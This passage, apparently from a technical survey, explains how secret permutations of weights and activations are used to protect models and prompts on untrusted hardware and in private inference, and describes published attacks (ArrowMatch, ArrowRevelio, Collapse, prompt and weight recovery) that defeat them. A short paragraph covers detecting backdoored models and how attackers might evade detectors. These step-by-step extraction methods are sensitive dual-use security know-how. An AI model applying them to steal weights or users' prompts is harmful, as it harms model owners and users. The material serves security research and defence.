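*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* builds such networks from equivariant layers, which must allow for a permutation's effect on two neighbouring weight matrices at once. For example, a layer could replace the weight from unit k to unit j with a combination of

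- the weight itself
- the sum of all weights into unit j
- the sum of all weights out of unit k
- the sum of all weights out of unit j, taken from the next matrix

with the same four coefficients for every j and k. Each of these sums moves with its unit when someone reorders the model. As in Deep Sets, a designer can stack such layers and add up the final outputs for each weight matrix to get an invariant classifier.

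Many weight-space networks work only for models of one architecture. *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying* (Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues, 2024) presents an encoder that predicts the properties of networks with mixed architectures and sizes, which makes the approach more practical for inspecting models from many sources.

A defender can use the same approach to look for backdoors by training a weight-space network on clean and backdoored models. If the detector is invariant to the order of units, an attacker cannot evade it by reordering the units of a backdoored model. The attacker could still try rescaling them, or use a kind of backdoor that was not in the detector's training data.

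## Secret reordering of weights on untrusted hardware

A matched reordering does not stop a thief, because the stolen model works as it is. To lock a model, a company must leave the reordering unmatched somewhere and keep the inverse permutation secret. Something must then apply the inverse each time the model runs, and the lock works only if that step stays secret.

### A permutation as a key

The simplest arrangement is to give paying customers the permutation, P, as a key. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, the customer uses P to reorder the coordinates of each token's vector before it enters the locked Transformer, and to restore the order afterwards. Without P, a ten-class image classifier was right about 10% of the time and a two-class review classifier about 50%, no better than guessing.

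A thief can also train the stolen model further and hope that it adapts. Xu and colleagues tested this, with the following accuracies:

| Model and training | ViT (images) | BERT (reviews) | GPT-2 (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked, ordinary fine-tuning | 97.74% | 94.00% | 94.03% |
| Locked, fine-tuned with the key | 97.94% | 93.72% | 93.66% |
| Locked, fine-tuned without the key | 78.03% | 77.25% | 86.16% |

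The thief does clearly worse than a customer, but the training curves for ViT and GPT-2 show the thief doing better than someone who starts from random weights. This is probably because all the layers inside the locked model still use the same order. Only the input and output are mismatched, so training has to correct the order in just those two places.

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) points out that sharing the key has another weakness, because a customer who has the key can pass it on with the model. It instead keeps the key in hardware that the customer cannot read and has that hardware authorise every request.

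### Dividing a model between a TEE and a GPU

These schemes are for models that run on the customer's own machine, such as a phone, a car or an office server. The customer controls the operating system and can read the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). A trusted execution environment (TEE) could run the whole model where the customer can't read it, but Li and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly 50 times. TEE memory is also limited. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, calculate that a single MLP matrix of LLaMA-3 8B takes up 224 MB as 32-bit integers, while some TEEs have 128 MB or less. Some recent server GPUs have their own TEEs, but most devices do not.

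Designers therefore split the work. The GPU does the large matrix multiplications with disguised weights, and the TEE holds the key and does only light operations, such as reordering a list of numbers. A customer can always send the model questions and train an imitation on the answers, so a scheme only has to ensure that the disguised weights give a thief no advantage over this black-box attack.

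### One layer of TransLinkGuard

TransLinkGuard gives each layer l two secret permutation matrices, πₗ for the residual stream and ρₗ for the hidden units of the MLP. Before release, the company applies πₗ to the attention matrices, the first half of the MLP and the normalisation weights, as in any reordering of the residual stream. It multiplies W_down, the last matrix of the MLP, by ρₗᵀ on the left. In a Llama model, a layer then runs as follows:

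1. The GPU receives the residual stream as xπₗ. The locked matrices cancel πₗ, so the queries, keys and values come out as usual.
2. W_Oπₗ puts the output of attention back in the order πₗ, so the GPU can add it to the residual stream. The sum is hπₗ.
3. The first half of the MLP cancels πₗ again and produces the hidden values a in their normal order.
4. The rows of W_down are in the order ρₗ, so a does not fit them. The TEE adds a random mask m to a and reorders the sum, which gives (a + m)ρₗ.
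5. The GPU multiplies this by ρₗᵀW_down and obtains aW_down + mW_down.
6. The TEE subtracts mW_down, adds h, and puts the result in the next layer's order, πₗ₊₁.

For example, let a = (4, 0, 7), let W_down be a single column (1, 2, −3), and let ρ move the third entry to the front. The correct output is 4 + 0 − 21 = −17. The GPU stores the column as (−3, 1, 2), and a thief who multiplies a by it gets 2. The TEE adds the mask m = (2, 5, 1) to a, reorders the sum with ρ, and sends the result, (8, 6, 5), to the GPU. The GPU returns −8, and the TEE subtracts mW_down = 9 to get −17.

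The mask is necessary because the GPU's owner has already seen a. If the TEE returned aρₗ without a mask, the owner could find the permutation by looking for each value of a in the new list. The system calculates with integers modulo a large prime so that a uniformly random mask hides a completely.

Unlike Xu and colleagues' scheme, this design has a mismatch in every layer. Li and colleagues report that it does not reduce accuracy and that a thief with less than 1% of the training data does barely better than a black-box attack.

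### Why a thief does not have to guess

The security argument for keeping the order secret is that the weights do not work in the wrong order, so a thief would have to guess the right one from the n! possible orders of n units.

Disordered weights are usually of little use as they stand. In *Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security, August 2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned models from TransLinkGuard's disguised weights with less than 1% of the training data. The resulting models performed close to chance and worse than a black-box imitation. Xu and colleagues' attacker did much better, but had the full training set and a model with only two mismatches.

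The count of n! orders is also correct, but a thief would have to guess among them only if nothing else revealed the order. Wang and colleagues assume that the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, since training from scratch is expensive. The thief can then identify the public model with known fingerprinting methods and download it.

Fine-tuning hardly changes the directions of the weight vectors. Wang and colleagues measured this with the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). The distance between a fine-tuned column and its public original averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.80 for the next closest public column and 0.995 for a random one. Reordering or rescaling the columns doesn't change their directions either. The same is true of rows.

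Xu and colleagues' key is exposed in the same way. P reorders the MLP's matrices on one side only and leaves the hidden units in place, so a thief can recover P by comparing one MLP matrix with its public original. The models in Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning tests all started from public weights.

### ArrowMatch

Wang and colleagues turned this observation into an attack called ArrowMatch. For each exposed column, it finds the public column with the smallest cosine distance and moves the exposed column to the public column's position. For a square matrix with 768 columns, this takes 589,824 comparisons. The attack then rescales each column to the length of its public counterpart and fine-tunes the whole model on a small set of labelled examples, less than 1% of the training data.

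They tested it on BERT-Base, GPT2-Base, ViT-Base and GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with seven datasets and five protection schemes. Besides TransLinkGuard, these were ShadowNet and Tempo, which reorder and rescale, and SOTER and TSQP, which rescale. In the three smaller models, ArrowMatch put 99.98% to 100% of the columns back in place and recovered their lengths with over 98% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of the stolen models under TransLinkGuard:

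| Model and task | Black-box imitation | Disguised weights, fine-tuned | ArrowMatch | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 44.08% | 5.37% | 89.89% | 92.76% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 55.28% | 50.92% | 91.74% | 91.86% |
| GPT2-Base, MNLI | 42.64% | 33.96% | 81.15% | 81.15% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 66.97% | 50.92% | 94.95% | 94.95% |

Over all schemes and tasks, ArrowMatch reached 1.67 times the accuracy of the black-box attack. A thief with the unprotected weights reached 1.70 times.

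A company could try to train its model to differ from the public one, so that the columns no longer match. TSQP does this by penalising similarity during training. The penalty has to stay small to keep the model accurate, and ArrowMatch still reached 1.64 times the black-box accuracy.

### ArrowCloak's mask

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that changes the directions. The company forms one secret vector v by adding up the private columns w₁, …, wₙ with random coefficients. It then replaces each column wᵢ with

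pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are random numbers, and finally shuffles the columns. To correct the GPU's result for an input X, the TEE needs only Xv, which is much cheaper to compute than a product with the whole matrix. On a real TEE, the protected GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input, compared with 23.3 seconds for running everything inside the TEE.

The exposed columns were now almost as far from their public originals as random vectors would be. ArrowMatch's average advantage over a black-box attack fell to 1.10 times.

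For a more general guarantee, Wang and colleagues appealed to learning with errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. It asks for a secret matrix S, given a random matrix A and the result B = AS + E modulo a large number, where E consists of small random errors. Let W be the private weights, W_pub the public ones, W_exp the exposed ones and T the secret matrix that undoes the disguise, so that W = W_exp T. Then

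W_pub = W_exp T + (W_pub − W)

This has the form of an LWE problem, with T as the secret and the changes from fine-tuning as the errors. Wang and colleagues checked that these changes are roughly normally distributed and large enough, and concluded that recovering T is hard.

In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found three faults in this argument. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, one must prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead wrote ArrowCloak as an LWE problem, which would at most show that an LWE solver could break ArrowCloak. Easy problems can have that property too. For example, a method for solving every polynomial equation would also solve x + 3 = 5.

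The conversion to integers also fails. It multiplies each matrix by the same large factor before rounding, so the product W_exp T is scaled twice and the other terms only once. With a factor of 10, the true equation 6 = 2 × 2 + 2 would become the false equation 60 = 20 × 20 + 20. Finally, LWE requires A to be uniformly random and E to be independent of it, but here both depend on the private weights.

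Liu and colleagues also broke the ArrowCloak scheme itself, with an attack they call ArrowRevelio. ArrowCloak masks every column with a multiple of the same vector v. If v pointed along the third axis, the mask would change only the third coordinate of each column, and the others would still match the public weights up to scale. In general, v can point anywhere, so the attack estimates its direction with a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the exposed columns are jointly largest. It then removes that direction from the columns, matches what is left to the public model by solving an assignment problem, and fits the remaining coefficients.

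ArrowRevelio needs the public model and the exposed weights, but no queries or training data. On six combinations of model and task, it recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the order. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to more than 99% of test inputs.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether more mask vectors would strengthen the defence by raising the number on BERT-Base from 64 to 512, out of 768 dimensions. The attack still recovered 99.98% of the order, but the stolen model's agreement with the original fell from 95.53% to 48.05%. Using enough mask vectors can therefore protect the values of the weights even after the order is known, but the TEE has to do much more computation to remove the mask.

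### One form for many disguises

Designers had so far answered each attack with another ingredient. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a paper from September 2026, examined what such ingredients can achieve in combination. They found that seven published schemes, including TransLinkGuard, SOTER, TSQP and ArrowCloak, disguise their weights with only four operations:

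| Operation | What it does | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Π | reorders the columns | every column's direction |
| D | rescales each column | every column's direction |
| S | adds a sparse mask, which changes few entries | nearly all the entries |
| L | adds a low-rank mask, built from a few shared vectors | everything outside the span of those vectors |

ArrowCloak combines Π, D and an L built from a single vector. The others use one operation each.

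Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four, in any order and with any repetitions, has the canonical form

(W + S + L) D Π

The proof moves every reordering to the end. This is possible because swapping two columns and then scaling them by 2 and 3 is the same as scaling them by 3 and 2 and then swapping them. Successive reorderings combine into one, as do successive rescalings. Reordering or rescaling a masked matrix W + L gives a reordered or rescaled W plus a mask that still has low rank, and the sum of two low-rank masks also has low rank. Sparse masks behave the same way. Any number of rounds of these operations therefore reduces to the canonical form with different parameters.

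This form has a common weakness. Each exposed column still comes from one private column, apart from a few changed entries and a component in a small subspace. Zhou and colleagues built an attack on the canonical form, called Collapse. It uses the fact that many schemes refresh their keys from time to time, so the device's owner can record several differently disguised copies of the same weights. The attack has three stages:

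1. **Align the copies.** Take k columns from each of two copies and compute the rank of the combined set, meaning the number of independent directions in it. If the low-rank masks have rank r and both sets come from the same private columns, the rank is k + 2r. Every column that differs adds one. With k = 32 and r = 2, a perfect overlap gives 36 and a single difference gives 37. By exchanging columns and watching the rank, the attack finds which columns correspond.
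2. **Remove the low-rank masks.** Two groups of columns from a pair of aligned copies have only the mask directions in common, so intersecting the spaces they span reveals those directions. With four aligned copies, the attack can solve for each column's mask and subtract it.
3. **Compare with the public model.** Match the columns by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and estimate their lengths. Replace the entries that differ most from the public model, which are probably the ones the sparse mask changed, with public values. Then fine-tune on at most 1% of the task data.

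Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the stolen models had these accuracies:

| Attack and protection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black-box imitation | 62.51% |
| Collapse against TransLinkGuard | 90.59% |
| Collapse against ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| Collapse against all four operations combined | 89.97% |
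| No protection | 91.11% |

These accuracies come from one run per setting. In three further runs on BERT-Base, the attack aligned every column correctly, recovered the full original order, and located the sparse mask's entries with about 99% precision and recall.

### Mixing columns and rows

Zhou and colleagues then extended the set of operations so that an exposed column no longer comes from one private column. Their new scheme exposes

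M_X⁻¹(W + L + S)M_W

and sends the GPU XM_X instead of the input X. M_W and M_X are sparse matrices with sparse inverses. In the version they tested, M_W makes each exposed column a mixture of two columns, and M_X⁻¹ mixes the rows in a similar way. Because each mixture has only two ingredients, the TEE can undo it cheaply. A protected BERT block took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

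Against this scheme, Collapse produced models with an average accuracy of 62.23%, about the same as a black-box attack, but the results varied widely. For the smaller Qwen model on SST-2, Collapse reached 66.94%, compared with 51.17% for the black-box attack. For ViT, it did worse than the black-box attack.

Zhou and colleagues say that they tested the scheme only against an unadapted version of Collapse and that they claim no formal guarantee. ArrowCloak also passed a test against the attack that preceded it. An attacker could adapt to the column mixing alone by looking for the two public columns behind each mixed one. A mixture of two columns lies close to the plane through two public columns, and 768 columns have only 294,528 pairs to try. Mixing the rows obstructs this search because it scrambles the coordinates in which the attacker would compare the columns, but how much protection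 that adds is an open question.

An earlier scheme, GroupCover, mixes larger groups of columns, which puts more load on the TEE. Zhou and colleagues note that it groups similar columns, so a thief may be able to guess the groups from the public weights.

### Reused noise

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all compare the protected weights with a public model. In February 2026, Saini and colleagues described an attack on TransLinkGuard that needs no such model and targets the mask m instead.

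The TEE has to subtract mW_down, and computing this product for a fresh random m is the kind of heavy multiplication the design was meant to avoid. In Saini and colleagues' implementation for LLaMA-3 8B, fresh masks delayed the first word of an answer by 187 seconds. A practical system would instead prepare a few noise vectors n₁, …, n_K and their products with W_down in advance, and make each mask by summing the vectors with new random coefficients. With K = 10, the delay fell to 3.6 seconds.

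The masks then no longer hide everything, because they all lie in a space of K dimensions. Suppose there are three hidden units and a single noise vector. The device's owner gives the TEE zeros in place of the hidden values and gets back pure noise, say (3, 6, 12). All later masks, once reordered, must be multiples of (1, 2, 4). The owner then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (5, 11, 20). The only multiple that leaves a single 1 and two zeros when subtracted is five times (1, 2, 4). The result is (0, 1, 0), so the secret order moves the first unit to second place.

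The full attack works the same way with K noise vectors. It needs slightly more than K queries to learn the noise and then one query per hidden unit. For LLaMA-3 8B, this took 14,346 queries and about 6 minutes per layer, while LLaMA-3.1 405B took about 101 minutes per layer. The same method recovers the order πₗ₊₁ of the next layer, so the owner can unlock the whole model one layer at a time. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on a set of mathematics problems, the same as the original.

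Adding more noise vectors slows the attack but does not stop it, and a TEE with 128 MB has room for at most about 56 per layer. The attack assumes an owner who feeds chosen values to the TEE, whereas Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues consider an owner who follows the protocol and only watches. Saini and colleagues also ran the attack on their own simulation of TransLinkGuard with precomputed noise. The attack works against precomputed noise, which is a way to make the scheme fast enough to use, but a version with fresh masks would resist it.

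SOTER and TSQP check the GPU's work for such interference by hiding test inputs with known answers among the real ones. However, they also build these tests from a small fixed set of vectors. Saini and colleagues showed that the GPU's owner can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

### Changing the secret order

Wang and colleagues recommend replacing the keys periodically, but this achieves very little if a scheme only reorders the weights. Snapshots of a matrix from before and after a key change contain the same columns in different places, so anyone who has both can match them exactly. The match does not reveal the original order, but it shows how to convert the new order into the previous one. A thief who has worked out one order can therefore work out all the later ones.

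A thief can also keep accumulating evidence when the key changes. If a TEE chose a new order and new noise vectors every minute to interrupt Saini and colleagues' attack, the thief would have to learn the new noise each time, which takes only a few more than K queries. The positions already found would still be usable, because the thief could match the rows of the old W_down to those of the new one.

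If the scheme also adds masks, changing them can help an attacker. Once two snapshots are in the same order and scale, subtracting W + L₂ from W + L₁ removes the private weights W and leaves L₁ − L₂, which exposes the directions of the masks. Collapse exploits this kind of comparison. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more frequent key changes can weaken protection. They kept the sparse mask fixed in their experiments, but they also outline a version of the attack for schemes that change it. That version repeats the rank tests on small random sets of rows, many of which contain no masked entries.

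### Models without a public relative

Wang and colleagues suggest that light schemes such as reordering may still be viable when no public version of the model exists, for example because the company trained it from scratch. ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio then have nothing to compare the weights with. Collapse can still align snapshots and remove low-rank masks, but it cannot restore the columns' original order. The defence also requires that the company never release an unprotected earlier version of the model, since an attacker could use that as the reference.

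Even then, a thief does not need the original order. Any order will do if all the layers agree on it, because the result is a matched reordering of the private model. In TransLinkGuard, the GPU's owner can observe much of what is needed to find one. For a Llama model, step 6 of the layer described above gives

xₗ₊₁πₗ₊₁ = (hπₗ)(πₗᵀπₗ₊₁) + a(W_downπₗ₊₁)

where xₗ₊₁ is the input to the next layer. The owner sees the left-hand side, hπₗ and a for every token that the model processes. The two remaining factors, πₗᵀπₗ₊₁ and W_downπₗ₊₁, are the same for every token, so the owner can solve for them as a system of linear equations. The solution gives the next layer's order relative to this one, and a copy of W_down that fits it. The thief never has to find ρₗ or remove a mask.

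In LLaMA-3 8B, each output coordinate has 18,432 unknowns (4,096 + 14,336), so about that many tokens would be enough if their activations were linearly independent. Rounding errors and rarely active hidden units would raise the number in practice. The calculation doesn't use a public model or any flaw in the noise.

To prevent it, the TEE would have to hide the activations as well as the weights. ArrowCloak does this by masking the input of every matrix multiplication on the GPU. But each mask needs its own correction, like mW_down in TransLinkGuard, and the computation this takes pushes designers towards reusing noise.

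## Shuffled activations in private inference

In private inference, a user wants a model's answer without revealing the prompt, and the provider wants to give the answer without revealing the weights. Cryptography can protect both without trusted hardware, but it is slow. Several protocols speed it up by letting one party see the activations (the values the network computes between input and output) in a shuffled order.

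### Why nonlinear layers are slow

Many of these protocols use additive secret sharing, which splits each number into two random shares that add up to it modulo some large number. Modulo 100, for example, 42 could become 90 and 52, and neither share alone reveals anything about the 42. To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply them, the parties make a short exchange of masked values, so linear layers add fairly little overhead.

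The parties cannot apply ReLU or softmax to their shares separately, so they have to replace such functions with polynomials or long series of comparisons, which takes dozens of rounds of messages. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, attribute 75% to 90% of the delay to the nonlinear layers. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CENTAUR*, report that a run of BERT-Base with a secret-sharing library took 881 seconds, 865 of them spent sending data.

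If a function f is permutation equivariant, meaning that f(Px) = P f(x), one party can receive the shuffled values Px, apply f to them in the clear, and return P f(x) for the others to put back in order. This takes two rounds of messages, however complicated f is. For an elementwise function such as ReLU, the protocol can shuffle the values of all tokens together. Softmax and layer normalisation combine the values within a row, so for these the protocol can only shuffle values within each row and reorder the rows.

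### Split learning, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur

Xu and colleagues proposed an early form of activation shuffling for split learning, in which a client and a server train a model together. The client keeps the data, the labels, the embedding layer and the final layer, and the server trains the Transformer in between. For each batch, the client shuffles the tokens before sending them and undoes the shuffle when the results come back. It can also reorder each token's coordinates with a fixed permutation.

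Xu and colleagues tested token shuffling on celebrity portraits, with an attacker who tried to reconstruct the images. They measured the reconstructions with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. When the client also filtered the images, shuffling lowered the attacker's score from 0.450 to 0.110, and accuracy stayed at about 90%. But the score compares images position by position, so a reconstruction with the right patches in the wrong places would also score badly. The researchers acknowledge that shuffling is less secure than homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers.

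*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines shuffling with secret sharing for language models. The provider and the user hold shares of all activations and compute the linear layers on them. At each nonlinear layer, the provider chooses a secret permutation, and the user receives the shuffled values and applies the function. A third party prepares random numbers in advance and learns the permutations, so it must not pass them to the user.

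STIP, which Yuan, Zhang and Li proposed in 2023, uses no secret sharing. The model's developer permutes the weights, gives them to a separate server, and sends the matching permutations to the user. The user reorders the coordinates of the embeddings and restores the order of the output, as with the permutation keys described earlier. STIP does not rely on shuffling tokens, because a short prompt has too few possible orders (ten tokens have only 3.6 million).

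Luo and colleagues found a leak in this design. The permutations of the queries and keys cancel in the product QKᵀ, so the server sees the true attention scores. An existing attack used only these scores to reconstruct the input to BERT-Large perfectly, and the input to GPT-2 Large with an overlap score of 96.7%. Their own scheme, Centaur, keeps STIP's permuted weights but splits the user's data into shares held by the developer and a cloud server. At nonlinear layers, the developer sends its share to the cloud server, which then sees the activations in shuffled order.

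| Scheme | Who sees shuffled activations | What the scheme shuffles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Server | Tokens, and optionally coordinates | Close to ordinary training |
| PermLLM | User | All values together at elementwise layers; values within rows, and the rows, elsewhere | About 3 seconds per token for a model with 6 billion parameters |
| STIP | Server | Coordinates | Close to ordinary inference |
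| Centaur | Cloud | Coordinates, MLP hidden units and the columns of attention scores | 5 to 30 times faster than earlier secret-sharing systems |

PermLLM's speed depends on a fast connection, with 10 milliseconds of delay and a bandwidth of one gigabit per second. With twice the delay and a tenth of the bandwidth, a token takes about 7 seconds. On the faster connection, PermLLM needed 0.12 seconds for one large Transformer layer, compared with 11 and 26 seconds for two fully encrypted systems. Part of the gain comes from sharing real numbers, hidden under noise 100 times their size. This is faster on a GPU than exact integer sharing, but it doesn't provide the perfect secrecy that integer sharing does.

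### The argument that shuffling is secure

The designers give two reasons for thinking shuffled activations are safe to reveal. The first is that there are too many possible orders to guess the right one. Zheng and colleagues calculate that 4,096 values have more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ possible orders, and Luo and colleagues put the chance of guessing the order of 1,280 values at about 1 in 2¹¹³⁷².

The other reason is statistical. Distance correlation measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other, from 0 for independent quantities up to 1. STIP and Centaur rely on a theorem about a vector x, a random square matrix A, a random permutation P and a random column b:

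average distance correlation of x and xAP ≤ average distance correlation of x and xb

On average, then, the shuffled vector xAP is no more strongly correlated with x than the single number xb is. The designers conclude that the shuffled vector reveals less about x than one number would, and that nobody could reconstruct x from one number.

However, an attacker can identify a token without finding the order. Shuffling keeps every value, so the attacker can sort the shuffled values and compare them with the sorted activations of each candidate token. Suppose the token "yes" gives the activations (0.2, 1.5, −0.7) and "no" gives (0.9, −0.4, 0.3). An attacker who sees (−0.7, 0.2, 1.5) knows that the token was "yes". With thousands of values, sorting is still easy, and two tokens are even less likely to have the same values.

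Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that the correlation theorem does not help either, because low distance correlation does not imply that reconstruction is difficult. They prove that, of two pairs of quantities, the pair with the lower distance correlation can be the only one that allows accurate reconstruction. For example, suppose a codebook assigns a random number to every word. If we number the words alphabetically, their codes have almost no correlation with those numbers, yet anyone with the book can decode them exactly.

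The claim about a single number is also doubtful, because a random weighted sum usually differs between two different vectors. That may be enough to pick the right token from a list, although Thomas and colleagues did not test this. The theorem also concerns one vector and one random matrix, but in a Transformer, attention makes each token's activations depend on the tokens before it, which an attacker can use.

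### Recovering prompts

Thomas and colleagues' attack threatens the user. It works on models with a causal mask, where a token's hidden state (its vector in the residual stream) depends only on that token and earlier ones. Suppose first that the attacker sees the hidden states after some layer in their normal order:

1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model up to that layer, as a prompt of length one. The token whose hidden state matches the first observed state is the first token of the prompt.
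2. Put that token in front of every token in the vocabulary, and compare the resulting second states with the second observed state.
3. Continue in the same way until the end of the prompt.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 50-token prompt takes at most 5 million trials, although there are 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts. Thomas and colleagues cut this to about 100 candidates per step by trying likely next words first, and recovered a 50-token prompt in about two minutes. GPUs round slightly differently from run to run, so the attack accepts any token whose state is close enough to the observed one.

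If the defence shuffles the coordinates, the attacker sorts the candidate and observed vectors before comparing them. If it shuffles the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with all the observed states that are still unmatched. Only one of these states can come from a prompt of length one, only one from that prompt with one more token, and so on. Together, the two changes handle PermLLM's shuffling of rows and of values within rows.

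Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens and hidden states from six layers. With both tokens and coordinates shuffled, it perfectly recovered 99.0–99.9% of the prompts for Gemma and 97.6–98.9% for Llama. Luo and colleagues had tested Centaur against three reconstruction attacks, which recovered almost nothing from shuffled activations. Those attacks train a network to invert the activations or adjust a dummy input until its activations fit, but none sorts the values and checks them against candidates.

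The attacker needs a model to run the candidates through, which is easy to get when the weights are open. In STIP and Centaur the server has only permuted weights, but these work just as well, because the candidates' states then come out permuted too. The server also lacks the table of token embeddings, but many models reuse that table as their output matrix, which the server has in permuted form. For models that don't, Thomas and colleagues suggest that the server collect the embeddings it sees in users' requests. It would still have to work out which token each embedding represents, as in a substitution cipher. Thomas and colleagues ran the attack on shuffled hidden states, not on complete implementations of STIP or Centaur.

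They also count PermLLM among the schemes they broke, but the attack would work there only if the shuffled values reached someone other than the user, who already knows the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had foreseen that someone might try inputs until the values matched, and they pointed out that only the user sees the shuffled values in PermLLM. The main danger in PermLLM is therefore to the provider's weights.

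### Recovering weights

Li and colleagues showed in May 2026 how a user can extract weights from protocols of this kind. In their attack, the user follows the protocol and only chooses the queries. Without shuffling, the user would see the input X and output Y of each linear layer, and could solve Y = XW for the weights W after enough queries. But the protocol uses a new permutation for every query, so the values from different queries are in different orders.

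To line up the shuffled activations, the attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly. The activations differ very slightly each time because these protocols store numbers with a fixed number of binary digits after the point, typically 18, and shorten them after each multiplication, which introduces a random error of about 0.000004 in the last digit. If the activations were identical each time, matching them would be trivial, but the equations would all be copies of one another and would not determine W.

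One query might therefore show the attacker (0.51, −0.20, 1.30) and the next (1.31, 0.50, −0.21). The attacker pairs 0.51 with 0.50, −0.20 with −0.21 and 1.30 with 1.31, though the differences are exaggerated here. Li and colleagues treat this as an assignment problem and solve it with the Hungarian algorithm. Sorting both lists gives an equally good pairing, because each entry is a single number. The attacker picks one query as the reference and reorders the values from all the others to match it.

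The attacker never learns what the reference order is, but does not need to. Suppose a layer computes 2a + 5b, and in the reference order b comes before a. Two queries with (a, b) = (1, 3) and (1.1, 3) then give the equations

3u + v = 17 and 3u + 1.1v = 17.2

The solution is u = 5 and v = 2, which are the correct weights in swapped order. The attacker uses the same reference query for every layer, so the weights recovered for the layer below have their outputs swapped too. Together, the two recovered layers form a matched reordering of the original ones.

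Li and colleagues prove this for consecutive layers. A Transformer also needs one order for the whole residual stream. An attacker could convert between the layers' reference orders by solving linear equations like those for TransLinkGuard.

The example also shows the main practical difficulty. If the user read 17.21 instead of 17.2, v would come out as 2.1, so an error of 0.01 grows tenfold. Nearly identical queries give nearly identical equations, which magnify small errors. Li and colleagues therefore sent 16 times as many queries as the largest layer has units, and discarded the directions in which the data hardly varied. They tested the attack on two small language models:

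| | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 32,768 | About 49,000 |
| Values matched correctly in the widest layer | 2,046 of 2,048 | 3,070 of 3,072 |
| Perplexity of the original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Perplexity of the stolen model | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Perplexity after brief fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The mean squared error of the matched activations was between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, and the recovered weights mostly differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² in L1 norm. These small errors made the stolen models clearly worse, and repairing the models took up to six minutes of fine-tuning.

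The queries would cost less than a dollar per model at an ordinary commercial service's prices, since the attacker can ask for one-word answers. Private inference is slower and probably more expensive. At PermLLM's 3 seconds per token, 49,000 queries sent one after another would take about 41 hours. Li and colleagues also expect the recovered weights to become less accurate as models grow, and they did not test a model of the size PermLLM was built for.

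Some protocols also keep the queries, keys and values encrypted. The attacker can then recover the product W_VW_O for each head, which is enough, although the errors for GPT-2 were larger. Recovering W_QW_Kᵀ is much harder because it would require solving for 768² = 589,824 unknowns per head in GPT-2. Li and colleagues leave this to future work.

They suggest computing layer normalisation under encryption and revealing only the shuffled inputs of softmax and the MLP's activation function. Every linear layer in a Transformer block would then have either its input or its output hidden, so the attacker could no longer set up the equations. Normalisation takes only one expensive operation per token, so the slowdown should be modest. They did not test this defence.

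### Adding noise

Noise could in principle hinder both attacks. Li and colleagues expect it to help only partly against weight recovery, because a provider cannot add much without making the model worse. Thomas and colleagues measured its effect on prompt recovery from Gemma-2-2B. In the table, recovery is the overlap between the reconstructed and original prompts at the layer where the attack worked best, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Performance is the score on a general benchmark relative to the unmodified model, and the scores slightly above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation.

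| Change to the model | Recovery, not shuffled | Recovery, tokens and coordinates shuffled | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 in the embeddings | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 in the embeddings | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

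Combining shuffling with a little noise defeated this version of the attack with no measurable downside, but Thomas and colleagues warned that an improved attack might still succeed. The conference version, *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, July 2025), reports that their attack remains effective against various defences based on permutation and noise.

### Splitting the prompt between parties

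*Hidden No More* also proposes a replacement for shuffling, called Cascade. It divides the prompt's tokens among several parties, so that none receives the complete sequence of hidden states. This hinders the attack, which reconstructs a prompt one token at a time and requires the earlier tokens to test the next. Thomas and colleagues report, based on theory and experiments, that Cascade resists their attack and earlier ones while remaining efficient.

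Cascade protects the user's prompt but not the provider's weights. It also depends on the parties keeping their parts of the hidden states separate, because together they would have the full sequence and could run the original attack.

### Mixing values instead of shuffling them

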